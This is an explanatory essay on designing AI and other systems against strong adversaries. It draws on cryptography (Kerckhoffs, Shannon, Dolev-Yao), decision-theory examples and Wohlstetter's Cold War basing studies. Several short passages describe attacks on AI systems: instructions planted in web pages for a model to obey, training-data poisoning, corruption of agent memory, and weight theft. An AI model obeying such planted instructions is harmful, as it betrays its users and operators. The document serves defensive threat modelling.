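# Planning for competent, well-resourced opponents when deploying AI

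## What it means to plan for a strong opponent

An opponent here is any person, group or state that tries to make a system fail or to steal from it. Some designers assume that a skilled opponent will study their system and attack its weakest point, and that this opponent may be richer than they are. Network security specialists and military planners have long worked on this assumption. Companies and armed forces that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) now have to decide whether to assume the same, and how much to pay for the protection this requires. The label *competitive realism* refers to this assumption below, though no established school of thought appears to go by that name.

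Planning for an opponent differs from planning for natural hazards because an opponent looks for weaknesses and adapts. An engineer with good wind records can estimate how many pylons in a power line will fall in a year and decide how much steel is worth buying. But a saboteur looks for the weakest pylon, and if the engineer strengthens that one, the saboteur goes to the next. In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, the nuclear strategist Wohlstetter (1968) contrasted a telephone network, whose main obstacles are terrain and storms, with weapons, whose success depends in good part on what a hostile government decides. He called planning for such hostile decisions "opposed-systems design".

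A defender should spend money differently against an opponent than against chance. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the two cases for a defender with a limited budget and several sites to protect. A defender who faces chance does best to concentrate the money on priority sites, where it has the most effect, while one who faces an opponent does best to spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable site. Neither solution matches the common practice of giving each site a proportional share.

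### The parts of the assumption

"Strong opponent" combines several claims, and a designer can accept some and reject others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a standard term for an opponent that fits all of them, *advanced persistent threat*. Such an opponent has expertise and significant resources, attacks by several routes (computer intrusion, physical entry, deception), keeps trying over a long period and adapts to the defender's efforts. An organisation that plans for this opponent accepts all of these claims at once, though each is worth examining separately.

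Planning for a strong opponent includes deciding how much knowledge of the system to assume the attacker has. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model's design, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about them and can only use the system as any customer would. Gray-box attacks fall in between. The catalogue describes full knowledge as a very strong assumption and black-box attacks as the most practical, but it still considers white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case. A designer can therefore test against an attacker with full knowledge without believing that one exists.

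Past attacks may mislead a defender about an opponent's skill. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an invented record of 2,111 attacks of two types. Type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B 11%, so the defender's experts advise protecting against A. The attacker knows, but the experts do not, that elite teams carried out nearly all the type A attacks and ordinary teams nearly all the type B ones. Elite teams succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, while ordinary teams succeeded in 5% and 10%. Type B is easier for both kinds of team, and protecting against A pushes the attacker towards B.

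Money and staff are separate from competence. A student with a laptop and almost no budget may be very good at attacking an AI model, while a ministry with thousands of employees may assign careless ones to the task. For designers facing a clever opponent with little money, it can be enough to make the attack cost more than it brings in, but this fails against an opponent who can pay any price the designer can impose.

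Patience is the willingness to wait for a good moment. In Brown and Cox's model, the attacker strikes only on a day when his chance of success is above some threshold, and the more patient he is, the higher he sets it. The defender can therefore learn little about his risk from an average day, and should look at the bad days, when a software fix is late or a guard is off sick. A patient attacker can also exploit AI agents, which plan, use tools such as web browsers and keep a memory between sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which a document corrupts an agent's long-term memory and affects its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session.

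Access is what the opponent can reach. Chu distinguishes outsiders, who can only place content where an agent may come across it, from legitimate users with bad intentions and from people inside the supply chain who can tamper with models or tools before delivery. A highly skilled outsider may be unable to do what a mediocre insider can do quickly.

Last, planning for a strong opponent means assuming they can act after seeing the defence. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces is called an adaptive attack. Opponents can adapt at very different speeds. Wohlstetter observed that major changes in weapons technology could take ten to fifteen years to take effect after they became visible, which gave designers time to foresee them. Someone attacking a chatbot can try a new wording within seconds.

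None of these parts shows that the opponent wants to attack. Wohlstetter himself noted that the aims of even very hostile governments are only partly incompatible. A designer can often estimate capability from budgets and past operations, but intention is harder to observe and can change after an election or a quarrel. Some planners respond by looking at capability alone, which means treating everyone who could attack as someone who will. That choice is defensible but expensive, and they should make it knowingly.

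A threat model is the designer's statement of who may attack a system, what they want, what they know, what they can reach and what they can spend. Chu's version has four dimensions: position, knowledge, goal and persistence. All but goal range from the weakest opponent to the strongest. Neither Chu nor Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by money, so a designer who worries about attacks by a state has to add it. The designer also has to say whether the system will operate in a contested environment, where an opponent jams, deceives, hacks or attacks it while it is in use.

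### How opponents attack AI systems

An attacker can give a model misleading inputs. For example, small changes to a stop sign can make a car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read during its work, hoping the system will obey them. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs to copy that model's abilities. A thief can obtain the model itself by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. An opponent may also attack what the model depends on, by cutting communication links or blinding sensors.

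Different specialists study different items on this list. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity. Chu covers agents and excludes the physical security of hardware. These limits are sensible for a survey, but a threat model copied from either would miss burglary or signal jamming.

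The gaps matter because an opponent who can choose where to attack will go through them. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, including the underlying model, its memory, its tools and the other agents it works with, and argues that a rational attacker will use whichever layer has no security control. A short proof supports this by showing that a filter that reads only one layer cannot detect an attack that leaves no trace there. The proof relies heavily on Chu's definition of the layers as non-overlapping, and real attacks may well leave traces in several. The practical advice still holds, since doubling the protection of one layer does little for a system whose other layers are open.

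### Minimax and expected loss: a worked example

Suppose a firm must choose between a light design that costs $1 million and a hardened one that costs $6 million. A breach would cost $40 million. These numbers are invented. The firm will face one opponent, either a criminal or a state, and its expected loss is the price of the design plus the chance of a breach times $40 million.

| Design | Price | Chance that a criminal breaches it | Chance that a state breaches it | Loss against a criminal | Loss against a state |
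|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 32 = 33 |
| Hardened | 6 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 6 + 0.8 = 6.8 | 6 + 12 = 18 |

Minimax is the rule of choosing the design with the smallest expected loss against its worst opponent. That loss is 33 for the light design and 18 for the hardened one, so a firm using minimax would buy the hardened design. It would do so even if the chance of meeting a state were one in a million, because the rule doesn't depend on that chance. A firm that looked only at the worst outcome, a successful breach, would buy the light design, because the loss from a breach is 41 with the light design and 46 with the hardened one.

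Expected loss is the average loss over the possible opponents, each weighted by its probability. Let *q* be the chance that the opponent is the state. The light design then loses 5 + 28*q* on average and the hardened design 6.8 + 11.2*q*. The hardened design is better when 16.8*q* exceeds 1.8, or when *q* is above about 11%. At 5% the averages are 6.4 for the light design and 7.4 for the hardened one, and at 20% they are 10.6 and 9.0.

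The value of *q* depends partly on which design the firm chooses, because opponents choose their targets partly by how weak they are. The firm therefore has to do more than estimate a single *q* and compare it with 11%. Suppose that the firm's analysts put *q* at 5% and the firm buys the light design. If the weakness of that design attracts the state and *q* rises to 20%, the firm's expected loss is 10.6. With the hardened design, *q* would have stayed at 5% and the expected loss would have been 7.4. If hardening kept the state away altogether, a 6.4% chance that the state attacks the light design would be enough to justify the hardened one.

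Strong protection can also attract an attacker. Brown and Cox mention one who reasons that a defender gives priority to what he values most, and who therefore takes strong protection as a sign that there is something worth stealing. They also show how an estimate of likelihood can make itself wrong. Experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender is ready for them and the bottom two because they are too hard. He carries out the third, so the two attacks that the experts ranked most likely have no chance of happening.

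Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can strike one of two ports. Both sides believe that an attack on port A would succeed with probability 0.3 and an attack on port B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at whichever port is hit. A defender using conventional analysis would expect an attack on B and spend all the money there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would and goes ahead, and with probability 0.4 he learns that it would not and attacks A instead. Defending B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the money saves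 576,000. The defender's probabilities were correct given what he knew, but they led him to the worse choice because the attacker would know more by the time he acted.

Brown and Cox recommend a rule that lies between minimax and expected loss. The defender writes down a range of probabilities that fit what he knows, then picks the design whose highest expected loss over that range is lowest. Assume for simplicity that the same range applies to both designs. If the firm is confident that *q* lies between 2% and 8%, the highest expected losses are 7.2 for the light design and 7.7 for the hardened one, so it should buy the light design. If the range extends to 15%, they are 9.2 and 8.5, so it should buy the hardened one. The rule gives the same answer as minimax when the range is 0 to 100%, and the same answer as expected loss when the range is a single number. The choice between minimax and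 expected loss therefore depends largely on how narrow a range the defender can justify.

### Four views

There are four main views on how such a firm should choose. Competitive realists, who assume the strongest opponent, would buy the hardened design because they think that nobody knows *q* well enough to rely on it and that weak designs raise it. Their most direct critics would design for the likely opponent, because they think that most organisations can tell they are well below the threshold and that the extra 5 has better uses.

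Advocates of resilience would instead reduce the cost of a breach. Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going during a successful attack and to recover afterwards. If the firm could cut the cost of a breach from 40 to 10 by adding 3 to the price of the light design, it would lose 5 against the criminal and 12 against the state, less than with the hardened design in both cases. Whether it could do this at that price depends on the system. The remaining critics argue that the hardened design's price of 6 omits some of the harm worst-case planning does, for instance to people burdened by the precautions, or when a rival state sees the precautions as a threat and responds.

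Evidence about AI bears on these disagreements in four areas. The argument for planning around the likely opponent assumes that attackers are mostly ordinary, so it matters how capable the attackers of AI systems have been so far. It also matters whether AI defences hold against opponents who adapt, because if they do not, no amount of spending will buy a hardened design. Theft of model weights by a state is a hard case for resilience because the owner cannot recall a copy. In military AI, a capable and hostile opponent is closest to certain, so the dispute over *q* matters much less there than how well the systems work under jamming and deception.

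## The case for assuming the strongest opponent in security engineering

Competitive realism has its longest record in cryptography. Kerckhoffs (1883), in *La cryptographie militaire*, attacked the French army's reliance on a secret code dictionary that it seldom let anyone below its commanders-in-chief use. He listed six requirements for a military cipher. Three concern convenience: the cipher must work over the telegraph, one person must be able to carry and operate it, and it must be easy to use. The other three were controversial at the time. Nobody should be able to break the cipher in practice, its users should be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will, and the cipher must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. *Kerckhoffs's principle*, as cryptographers now call it, is that a cipher must stay safe when the enemy has everything except the key.

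Kerckhoffs could make this demand without suspecting anyone of treason. When many officers carry code tables and devices into battle, the enemy may capture a set in any engagement. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida. An army with a secret design also has to restrict who may use it, so most of its officers go without. Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

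Some officers thought this excessive. They argued that orders in war matter for three or four hours, so a cipher that takes the enemy that long to break is good enough, especially if the army can change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. The officers had also considered the threat to only a single message, though the army would use the cipher for years. Once the enemy had solved one message, he could immediately read later ones in the same key, and the army could not count on changing keys whenever it wished during a long campaign.

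A key is a better secret than a design because it is small and its owners can replace it. If a spy copies a key, the correspondents can choose another, but if he copies a secret design, the army needs a new system and has to get it to everyone. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes more generally that any secret is a potential source of failure, so a designer should have few of them and make them easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the part about replacement.

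### The enemy knows the system

Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, made the principle part of a mathematical theory. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", including the probability of each key, and lacks only the key itself. He gave two answers to the objection that real codebreakers often don't know which cipher they face. First, a codebreaker can treat the unknown type of cipher as part of the key, so hiding a choice between three types makes the search only about three times as long. Second, he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

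Shannon described cipher design as a game. The designer chooses a cipher, and the codebreaker learns which one it is before choosing a method of attack, so every attack is adaptive. The designer should pick the cipher that takes the most work to break by the best method. This is minimax with the codebreaker's work in place of the defender's loss.

A cipher may resist all the standard attacks and still be a poor one. Shannon thought many systems had this weakness, because their designers made them resistant to known methods and codebreakers then invented new ones. He suggested that designers either describe the possible attacks in terms general enough to cover methods nobody has tried yet, or build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem already known to be laborious.

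Computer security adopted much of this thinking. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) include "open design" among eight principles for protecting shared computers. Under this principle, protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening the protection, and sceptical customers can check it too. Saltzer and Schroeder add that keeping a widely distributed system secret is not realistic.

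They also explain why surviving weak attacks is little evidence that a defence is secure. A secure system has to prevent every unauthorised use, and showing that it does would require anticipating every threat. Ordinary users do not reveal the mistakes, because they rarely try to get access they should not have. When specialists tried to break into a large number of general-purpose systems of the time, they found in every case that users could write programs to reach information they had no right to see.

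Attackers also share what they learn. Kerckhoffs mentions a 1793 book in which a writer named Dlandol published the keys to several ciphers that French royalists used in letters to émigrés. Anyone who intercepted such a letter could then use the book to read it. A designer who expects only attackers of average skill therefore has to consider what they could do after a more skilled attacker has published his methods.

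Deployed systems tend to stay in use after the threat estimates behind them are out of date. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possible values. It may be adequate against someone typing each guess at a terminal, but a computer making a million guesses a second can try them all in under half a second. *The Unbreakable Cipher*, a paper the US Defense Department hosts online, makes a similar point about the opponent's intelligence. Two people who talk over a hostile child's head cannot rely on his stupidity for long, because he will grow up.

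### An opponent who controls the network

In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) extended the assumption from the cipher to the network that carries the messages. They studied protocols, the fixed sequences of messages by which two users exchange a secret. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message to Bob with a key Bob has published, but only Bob can decrypt it. Dolev and Yao's opponent can obtain any message on the network, alter or replay it, and pose as someone else. The opponent is also a legitimate user, so other users will answer him.

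One of their examples shows how such an opponent can learn a secret without breaking any encryption. In the protocol, Alice encrypts a secret for Bob and sends it with her name attached. Bob is supposed to decrypt it, encrypt it again for Alice and send it back as confirmation. The opponent intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it to Bob. Bob follows the protocol and sends the secret back encrypted for the opponent.

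Alice and Bob can prevent this by putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text, and Dolev and Yao prove that the repaired protocol is secure against their opponent. They then show that adding a second layer of encryption makes the protocol breakable again, because the recipient now removes two layers from each message. The opponent takes Bob's reply to Alice, wraps it in a layer of his own and sends it to her as a new message. Alice removes his layer and one of the layers protecting the secret, then returns the result to him, and after a second round he has the secret.

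Few people would guess that extra encryption could weaken a protocol, and Dolev and Yao conclude that informal arguments for security are prone to error. Their method also showed a flaw in a protocol by Diffie and Hellman, the inventors of public-key encryption. Assuming a very strong opponent helped because Dolev and Yao did not have to guess what the opponent would try. They defined everything the opponent could do and then worked out procedures that decide, for two families of protocols, whether any combination of those actions reveals the secret.

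### Why the assumption is cheap in cryptography

A modern key is a string of bits, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker with a billion machines, each trying a billion keys a second, would try 10^18 keys a second and need about 10^13 years to try them all. If he buys a thousand times as many machines, the defender can cancel the gain by adding ten bits, because 2^10 is 1,024.

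Shannon made the same calculation for a much smaller key. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26! (about 4 × 10^26) ways to do this, so the key is about 88 bits, short enough to write on a slip of paper. Shannon calculated that a machine trying a million keys a second would take an average of 3 × 10^12 years to find the right one. He used half the true number of keys, so the answer is closer to 6 × 10^12 years. The table instead gives the time needed to try every key.

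| Key | 10^6 tries a second | 10^18 tries a second | 10^21 tries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's (about 88 bits) | 10^13 years | 13 years | 5 days |
| 128 bits | 10^25 years | 10^13 years | 10^10 years |
| 138 bits | 10^28 years | 10^16 years | 10^13 years |

If a designer in 1949 had chosen the smallest key that would resist Shannon's machine for a century, it would have been far too short to resist later attackers. Adding forty bits to a key cancels a trillionfold increase in the attacker's speed, and the defender only has to store a slightly longer key and do a little more computation.

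Defenders can afford to plan for the strongest opponent because of this ratio between the attacker's costs and their own, more than because of caution. In the example of the firm choosing between a light and a hardened design, hardening cost an extra $5 million, so the choice depended on the chance of facing a state. Had hardening cost an extra $1,000, the hardened design would have had the lower expected loss even if the firm were certain to face only a criminal, at about $1.8 million against $5 million for the light design. The firm would then choose the hardened design under either minimax or expected loss, without having to estimate who the opponent is.

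Even in cryptography, assuming the strongest possible opponent is practical only up to a point. Shannon proved that a cipher can be perfectly secret, so that an enemy with unlimited time and staff learns nothing from an intercepted message. But the key must then be at least as long as all the messages sent. That much key is hard to supply for an army that sends messages all day, so most users accept a short key and assume an opponent with enormous but finite resources.

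The ratio also depends on the attacker having no shortcut. The simple substitution cipher has 26! keys and is still weak, because some letters are more common than others. Shannon calculated that counting the letters in a message of 200 characters reduces the possible keys from about 4 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^14. If a codebreaker could test the key piece by piece, halving the remaining keys each time, he would need only about 88 tests to search all 26! keys. Shannon considered vulnerability to this piecemeal attack the crucial weakness of most ciphers. A long key therefore provides its calculated strength only if the cipher has no such weakness. The main evidence that it has none is usually that many skilled people have looked for one and failed, and open design makes that search possible.

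### Ways round the cipher

The Spaniard who obtained Suchet's cipher stole it rather than solving it. Attackers can often get around good encryption in similar ways: they deceive or bribe someone with access, break into a computer where the message is readable, or tamper with equipment before it reaches its buyer.

Saltzer and Schroeder recognized how much this limits calculations like those in the table. They call the effort needed to get past a protection its *work factor* and advise designers to compare it with the attacker's resources. But they do not count this among their eight principles, because it applies only imperfectly to computers. Many protections cannot be defeated systematically, so attackers wait for a hardware failure or look for a programming mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. They warn that designers who concentrate on mechanisms that are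 logically impossible to defeat may become falsely confident in the system as a whole.

A mathematical proof has the same limitation. Dolev and Yao assume that nobody can break the encryption or tamper with the public list of keys, and they acknowledge that other kinds of sabotage exist. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* describes their opponent as much stronger than the ones researchers usually assume in secure distributed computing. Yet cryptographers later broke a protocol that had passed a proof of this type by attacking the encryption in a way the model left out, so an opponent assumed to be as strong as possible in one respect can still be weaker than a real one in another.

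Protection also fails when people do not use it. Kerckhoffs quotes a French general who said that Napoleon's army had stopped using ciphers by 1814. Napoleon's staff sent the orders recalling his garrisons in plain French, and the enemy captured most of those orders. This is why Kerckhoffs insisted on ease of use, and Saltzer and Schroeder have a similar principle. They also allow that a code of ethics, or general ignorance of computers, may sometimes protect information well enough without any technical measures. Security economists have since used similar observations to argue more broadly against worst-case design.

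Competitive realists can accept all this and argue that designers should apply the assumption more widely. A spy who has to bribe a clerk because he cannot break the cipher takes more risk and probably reads less than one who can decode everything from a safe distance. Dolev and Yao's stated assumptions also give the designer a list of other things to guard. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves recommend an expansive view of the problem so that the strategy has no gaps.

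This reply is right about where designers should look, but it does not show that they can afford to fix the weaknesses they find. Adding ten bits to a key takes little extra computation, but protecting clerks against bribery means vetting and supervising each of them, so the cost grows with the number of clerks. Assuming the strongest opponent becomes more expensive as designers apply it further from the cipher, and they can no longer justify it there by its low cost.

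### The attacker's knowledge in machine learning

Nobody knows of a comparable ratio for the defences of machine-learning systems. A company can train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests or put a filter in front of it, but it cannot calculate how much work an attacker needs to find a wording that succeeds, or cheaply multiply that work by a thousand. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 complaint about computer protections fits these defences well.

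Part of the explanation may be that a chatbot has no equivalent of the key. Encryption works because the intended reader has information that the enemy lacks. *The Unbreakable Cipher* notes that if both have exactly the same information, a message that one can understand must be understandable to the other. The attacker of a public chatbot is often a customer with the same access as every other customer, so the defence has to tell attackers from other customers by what they write. Such defences may still hold against adaptive attacks, but how well they do so has to be found by experiment, whereas a cipher's designer can at least start from a calculation.

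Official US guidance leaves designers of AI systems to decide how much an attacker knows, rather than telling them to assume the attacker knows everything. The March 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by five features: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because they think it depends too much on the application. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST lists this edition as final, with minor corrections and no successor.

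It can be cheap to assume that the attacker knows the defence, even when the cost ratio does not favour the defender. In a test, the company explains the defence to the testers and gives them access to the model, which costs little if it employs or trusts them. The expense comes later, when the company must decide how many of the weaknesses they find it will pay to fix. It has no equivalent of cryptography's tables of recommended key lengths to guide that decision.

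## The case for assuming the strongest opponent in military strategy

Military planners have had to assume a strong opponent even where attack is cheaper than defence. A cryptographer can lengthen a key at almost no expense, but an air force that builds another base gives the enemy another target, which he can destroy for much less than it cost to build. In the 1950s the United States relied on the bombers of its Strategic Air Command (SAC) to deter a Soviet nuclear attack. Albert Wohlstetter worked on this problem at RAND, a research organisation sponsored by the US Air Force. He thought deterrence was feasible, provided planners stopped expecting the enemy to attack in whatever way suited the planners.

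### Western-preferred Soviet strategies

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that nuclear weapons deter an enemy only if they can survive its first strike. One old bomber might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground, so a country with more weapons than its enemy may still be unable to retaliate. Most Western writers of the time believed that deterrence was automatic because each side had enough bombs to ruin the other. Wohlstetter thought the United States had missed his point in 1957, when it responded to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, by speeding up its own bomber and missile programmes.

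To judge what would survive, a defender has to work out how the enemy would attack. Wohlstetter found that commentators credited the Soviet Union with large forces and then assumed it would use them clumsily. In their accounts, the bombers came in a mass over the Arctic, through the American radar line, and refuelled over Canada. Some writers expected days of visible troop movements beforehand. Such attacks would give the United States plenty of warning, so any reasonable Russian planner would rank them low. Wohlstetter called them "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". He noticed the same habit on the Soviet side, where, according to reports of military exercises, the attacking force generally used atomic weapons and the defending force did not.

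Wohlstetter then used numbers to check some popular claims. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Russian attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would almost certainly never take off. Even if each stood at a separate site, in a shelter that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, its chance of surviving would be about one in a million.

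He did not show his working, but it is easy to see why the chance is so small. Ten thousand missiles allow a thousand for each bomber. If each missile has a 1.4% chance of destroying its target, independently of the others, a bomber has about a one in a million chance of surviving all thousand. The result depends heavily on the enemy's wealth, and Rovere had made his imaginary opponent extremely rich without noticing what such an opponent could do. With a tenth as many missiles, each bomber would have about a one in four chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one of the ten survived would be 94%.

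Another journalist, Joseph Alsop, argued that an attacker would have to hit 400 SAC bases in NATO countries alone within a very short time. Wohlstetter answered that Alsop had overestimated the number of bases more than tenfold. Many people also believed that a third of SAC's bombers were in the air and ready for combat at any moment. Public testimony showed that the average bomber flew 31 hours in a 732-hour month, about 4% of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs.

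Some military commentators found the uncertainty of nuclear war reassuring because an attacker could not be sure of success. Wohlstetter thought they were confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. A closed state knows how many missiles it has and how accurate they are, but it can hide this from the defender, and it can choose the day it attacks. He cited Robert Brooke-Popham, the British commander in the Far East, who told reporters on 3 December 1941, four days before Japan attacked, that there was "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan".

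Wohlstetter needed a separate argument to show that a capable enemy might want to attack. He said Soviet leaders would compare the risk of attacking with the risk of waiting. Their country had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If they faced defeat in a smaller war, or a revolt in Eastern Europe that might spread, a surprise attack could look like the smaller risk, especially if they expected little retaliation. The chance of an attack therefore depended partly on how well the Americans protected their bombers, just as the firm that chose a light design could attract the state it hoped to avoid. But Wohlstetter never estimated that chance, and American estimates of Soviet missile numbers around 1960 were much too high.

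### Six hurdles

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a force must clear before it can be said to deter. It has to:

1. operate in peacetime, year after year, at a bearable cost and without serious accidents;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. receive a decision to retaliate;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission;
5. get past the enemy's fighters and missiles;
6. destroy the target, even if the enemy has built shelters or evacuated people.

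Suppose a bomber has an 80% chance of clearing each of the six hurdles once it has cleared those before it. Its chance of clearing all six is 0.8^6, or 26%. If the enemy studies the force and finds a way to cut one of these chances to 10%, for instance by destroying the radio stations that would pass on the order to retaliate, the overall chance falls to 3%. The average over the six hurdles falls only from 80% to 68%, so a planner who rated the force by its average would notice only a modest decline.

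The planner also gains far more by spending money on the weak hurdle than on any other. Raising one of the other five from 0.8 to 1 increases the overall chance only from 3% to 4%, while raising the weak one from 0.1 to 0.4 increases it to 13%. Buying two kinds of weapon with different weaknesses also helps. If half the force does not depend on the radio stations, the overall chance is still about 15% even if the stations are destroyed.

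A submarine carrying Polaris missiles, for example, was hard to find, so it had a good chance of surviving an enemy attack. But the enemy might jam its communications or destroy the centres that sent its orders. Its missiles were also small, with little room for decoys to confuse the enemy's defences, and they carried modest warheads of low accuracy. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons landing within about two miles of their targets might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 if they had no shelters. If they had strong shelters, it would take about 60 weapons to kill as many.

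More bases could not solve the problem, because each one cost the defender more than it cost the enemy to destroy. A squadron of heavy bombers with its supporting aircraft cost perhaps $500 million over five years, while an enemy missile cost about $16 million. Even if the enemy had to fire three missiles to be confident of a hit, he would spend $48 million to destroy forces that cost about ten times as much. Wohlstetter accepted that some dispersal was essential, but thought a defender who relied mainly on numbers would run out of money before the enemy did.

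### The bomber-basing study

Wohlstetter's confidence about these matters came from an earlier study of where the Air Force should keep its bombers. RAND began it in the summer of 1951 to answer questions from the Air Staff, finished the first phase in 1953 and briefed the results widely within the service. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared bases by their distance to the targets, to good entry points into the enemy's defences, to the source of supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack the base. Bases close to the Soviet Union were nearer their targets but more exposed to attack.

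*Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1952) considered a bomber force based overseas, close to its targets, that could mount more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from the United States. Whether this advantage mattered, they wrote, depended on how the campaign developed over time. In a long campaign each bomber flies many missions, so shorter trips save a great deal. By 1958 Wohlstetter thought a long campaign was unnecessary, because a few hydrogen bombs do so much damage, and unlikely to be possible once the Soviet Union could strike the bases. The Soviet Union might be able to drop 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on a nearby base as on one in America, with much less warning.

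The study compared four ways of basing bombers. They could operate permanently from overseas bases near the Soviet Union, operate from bases at an intermediate distance, or be based in the United States and refuel either in the air or on the ground at overseas airfields. Wohlstetter later gave the relative costs of achieving the same performance, shown here with the cheapest arrangement as 1.

| Arrangement | Moderate Soviet attack | Heavier Soviet attack |
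|---|---|---|
| US bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | 1 | 1 |
| Overseas bases | about 1.5 | about the same as US bases with refuelling in the air |
| US bases, refuelling in the air | about 2 | about the same as overseas bases |
| Intermediate bases | nearly 3 | more than 3 |

If the enemy does not attack the bases, the cost of a bomber force rises with its distance from the target, and overseas bases look best. Even a moderate attack reverses this, but assuming a heavier one does not change which option is best. The Air Force therefore did not need to know how strong the Soviet Union would become, whereas the firm choosing between a light and a hardened design had to know *q*. The figures, which come from one of the study's own leaders, support taking the enemy's response seriously much more than assuming the strongest possible enemy.

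In the early 1950s the Air Force recalled many of its bombers to the United States and kept the overseas bases chiefly for refuelling, especially on the way home. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter called those bases indispensable and complained that a critic had misread him. The bombers were still not safe at home. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) recommended 50 further, interdependent measures to give them more warning, let more of them escape and help the force recover after an attack.

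### Designing against an opponent

In his 1968 essay on opposed-systems design, Wohlstetter traced such studies to the operational research of the Second World War, which looked for the best use of existing equipment, such as how to route destroyers hunting for submarines. After the war, analysts looked further ahead and could propose new equipment and organisations. They could also question the aims, which might cost too much or conflict with one another.

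Analysts in these studies had to invent alternatives as well as compare existing ones. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1958) included devising systems among the analyst's tasks, and ten years later he called such invention crucial to the most successful studies. In the basing study, for example, a planner who considered only basing bombers at home or overseas would have had to choose between a long flight and a vulnerable base. The cheapest arrangement kept the bombers at home and used foreign airfields for refueling.

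The studies looked no more than ten to fifteen years ahead, because major changes in weapons technology took about that long to take effect. In 1953, for example, experts recognised that light hydrogen bombs would transform long-range missiles, but even a crash programme costing billions could not make such missiles the bulk of either side's force before the 1960s. Beyond about a decade, political possibilities, such as losing the right to use foreign bases, became too numerous to analyse.

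Even a good design eventually stops working, because the enemy keeps improving his weapons. At the start of the 1950s, Wohlstetter and his colleagues designed a system in which radar warning would give bombers time to take off. When they finished, they expected it to work for about seven more years. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the defences planned for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with essentially no warning. For the 1960s they proposed putting the force in strong shelters, which they expected to fail in turn once missiles became accurate enough. The first version of the study had a subsection called "After After 1960". Wohlstetter added that smaller nuclear powers tended to be about ten years behind, so the threat their forces were designed to meet had passed by the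 time the forces were finished.

Planners may also be wrong about who the opponent is. The Americans conceived the B-36 bomber shortly after France fell in 1940, so that they could still bomb Germany with conventional explosives if Britain fell too. The bomber instead spent its service ready to carry nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, and the Air Force retired it some seventeen years after it was conceived.

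Wohlstetter handled such uncertainty in almost the opposite way to worst-case planning. He recommended resolving every doubt in favour of the existing plan. If a rival design still came out far ahead, the remaining uncertainty did not matter to the decision. This works only when the difference is large, which he thought was common because large bureaucracies are slow to change their plans.

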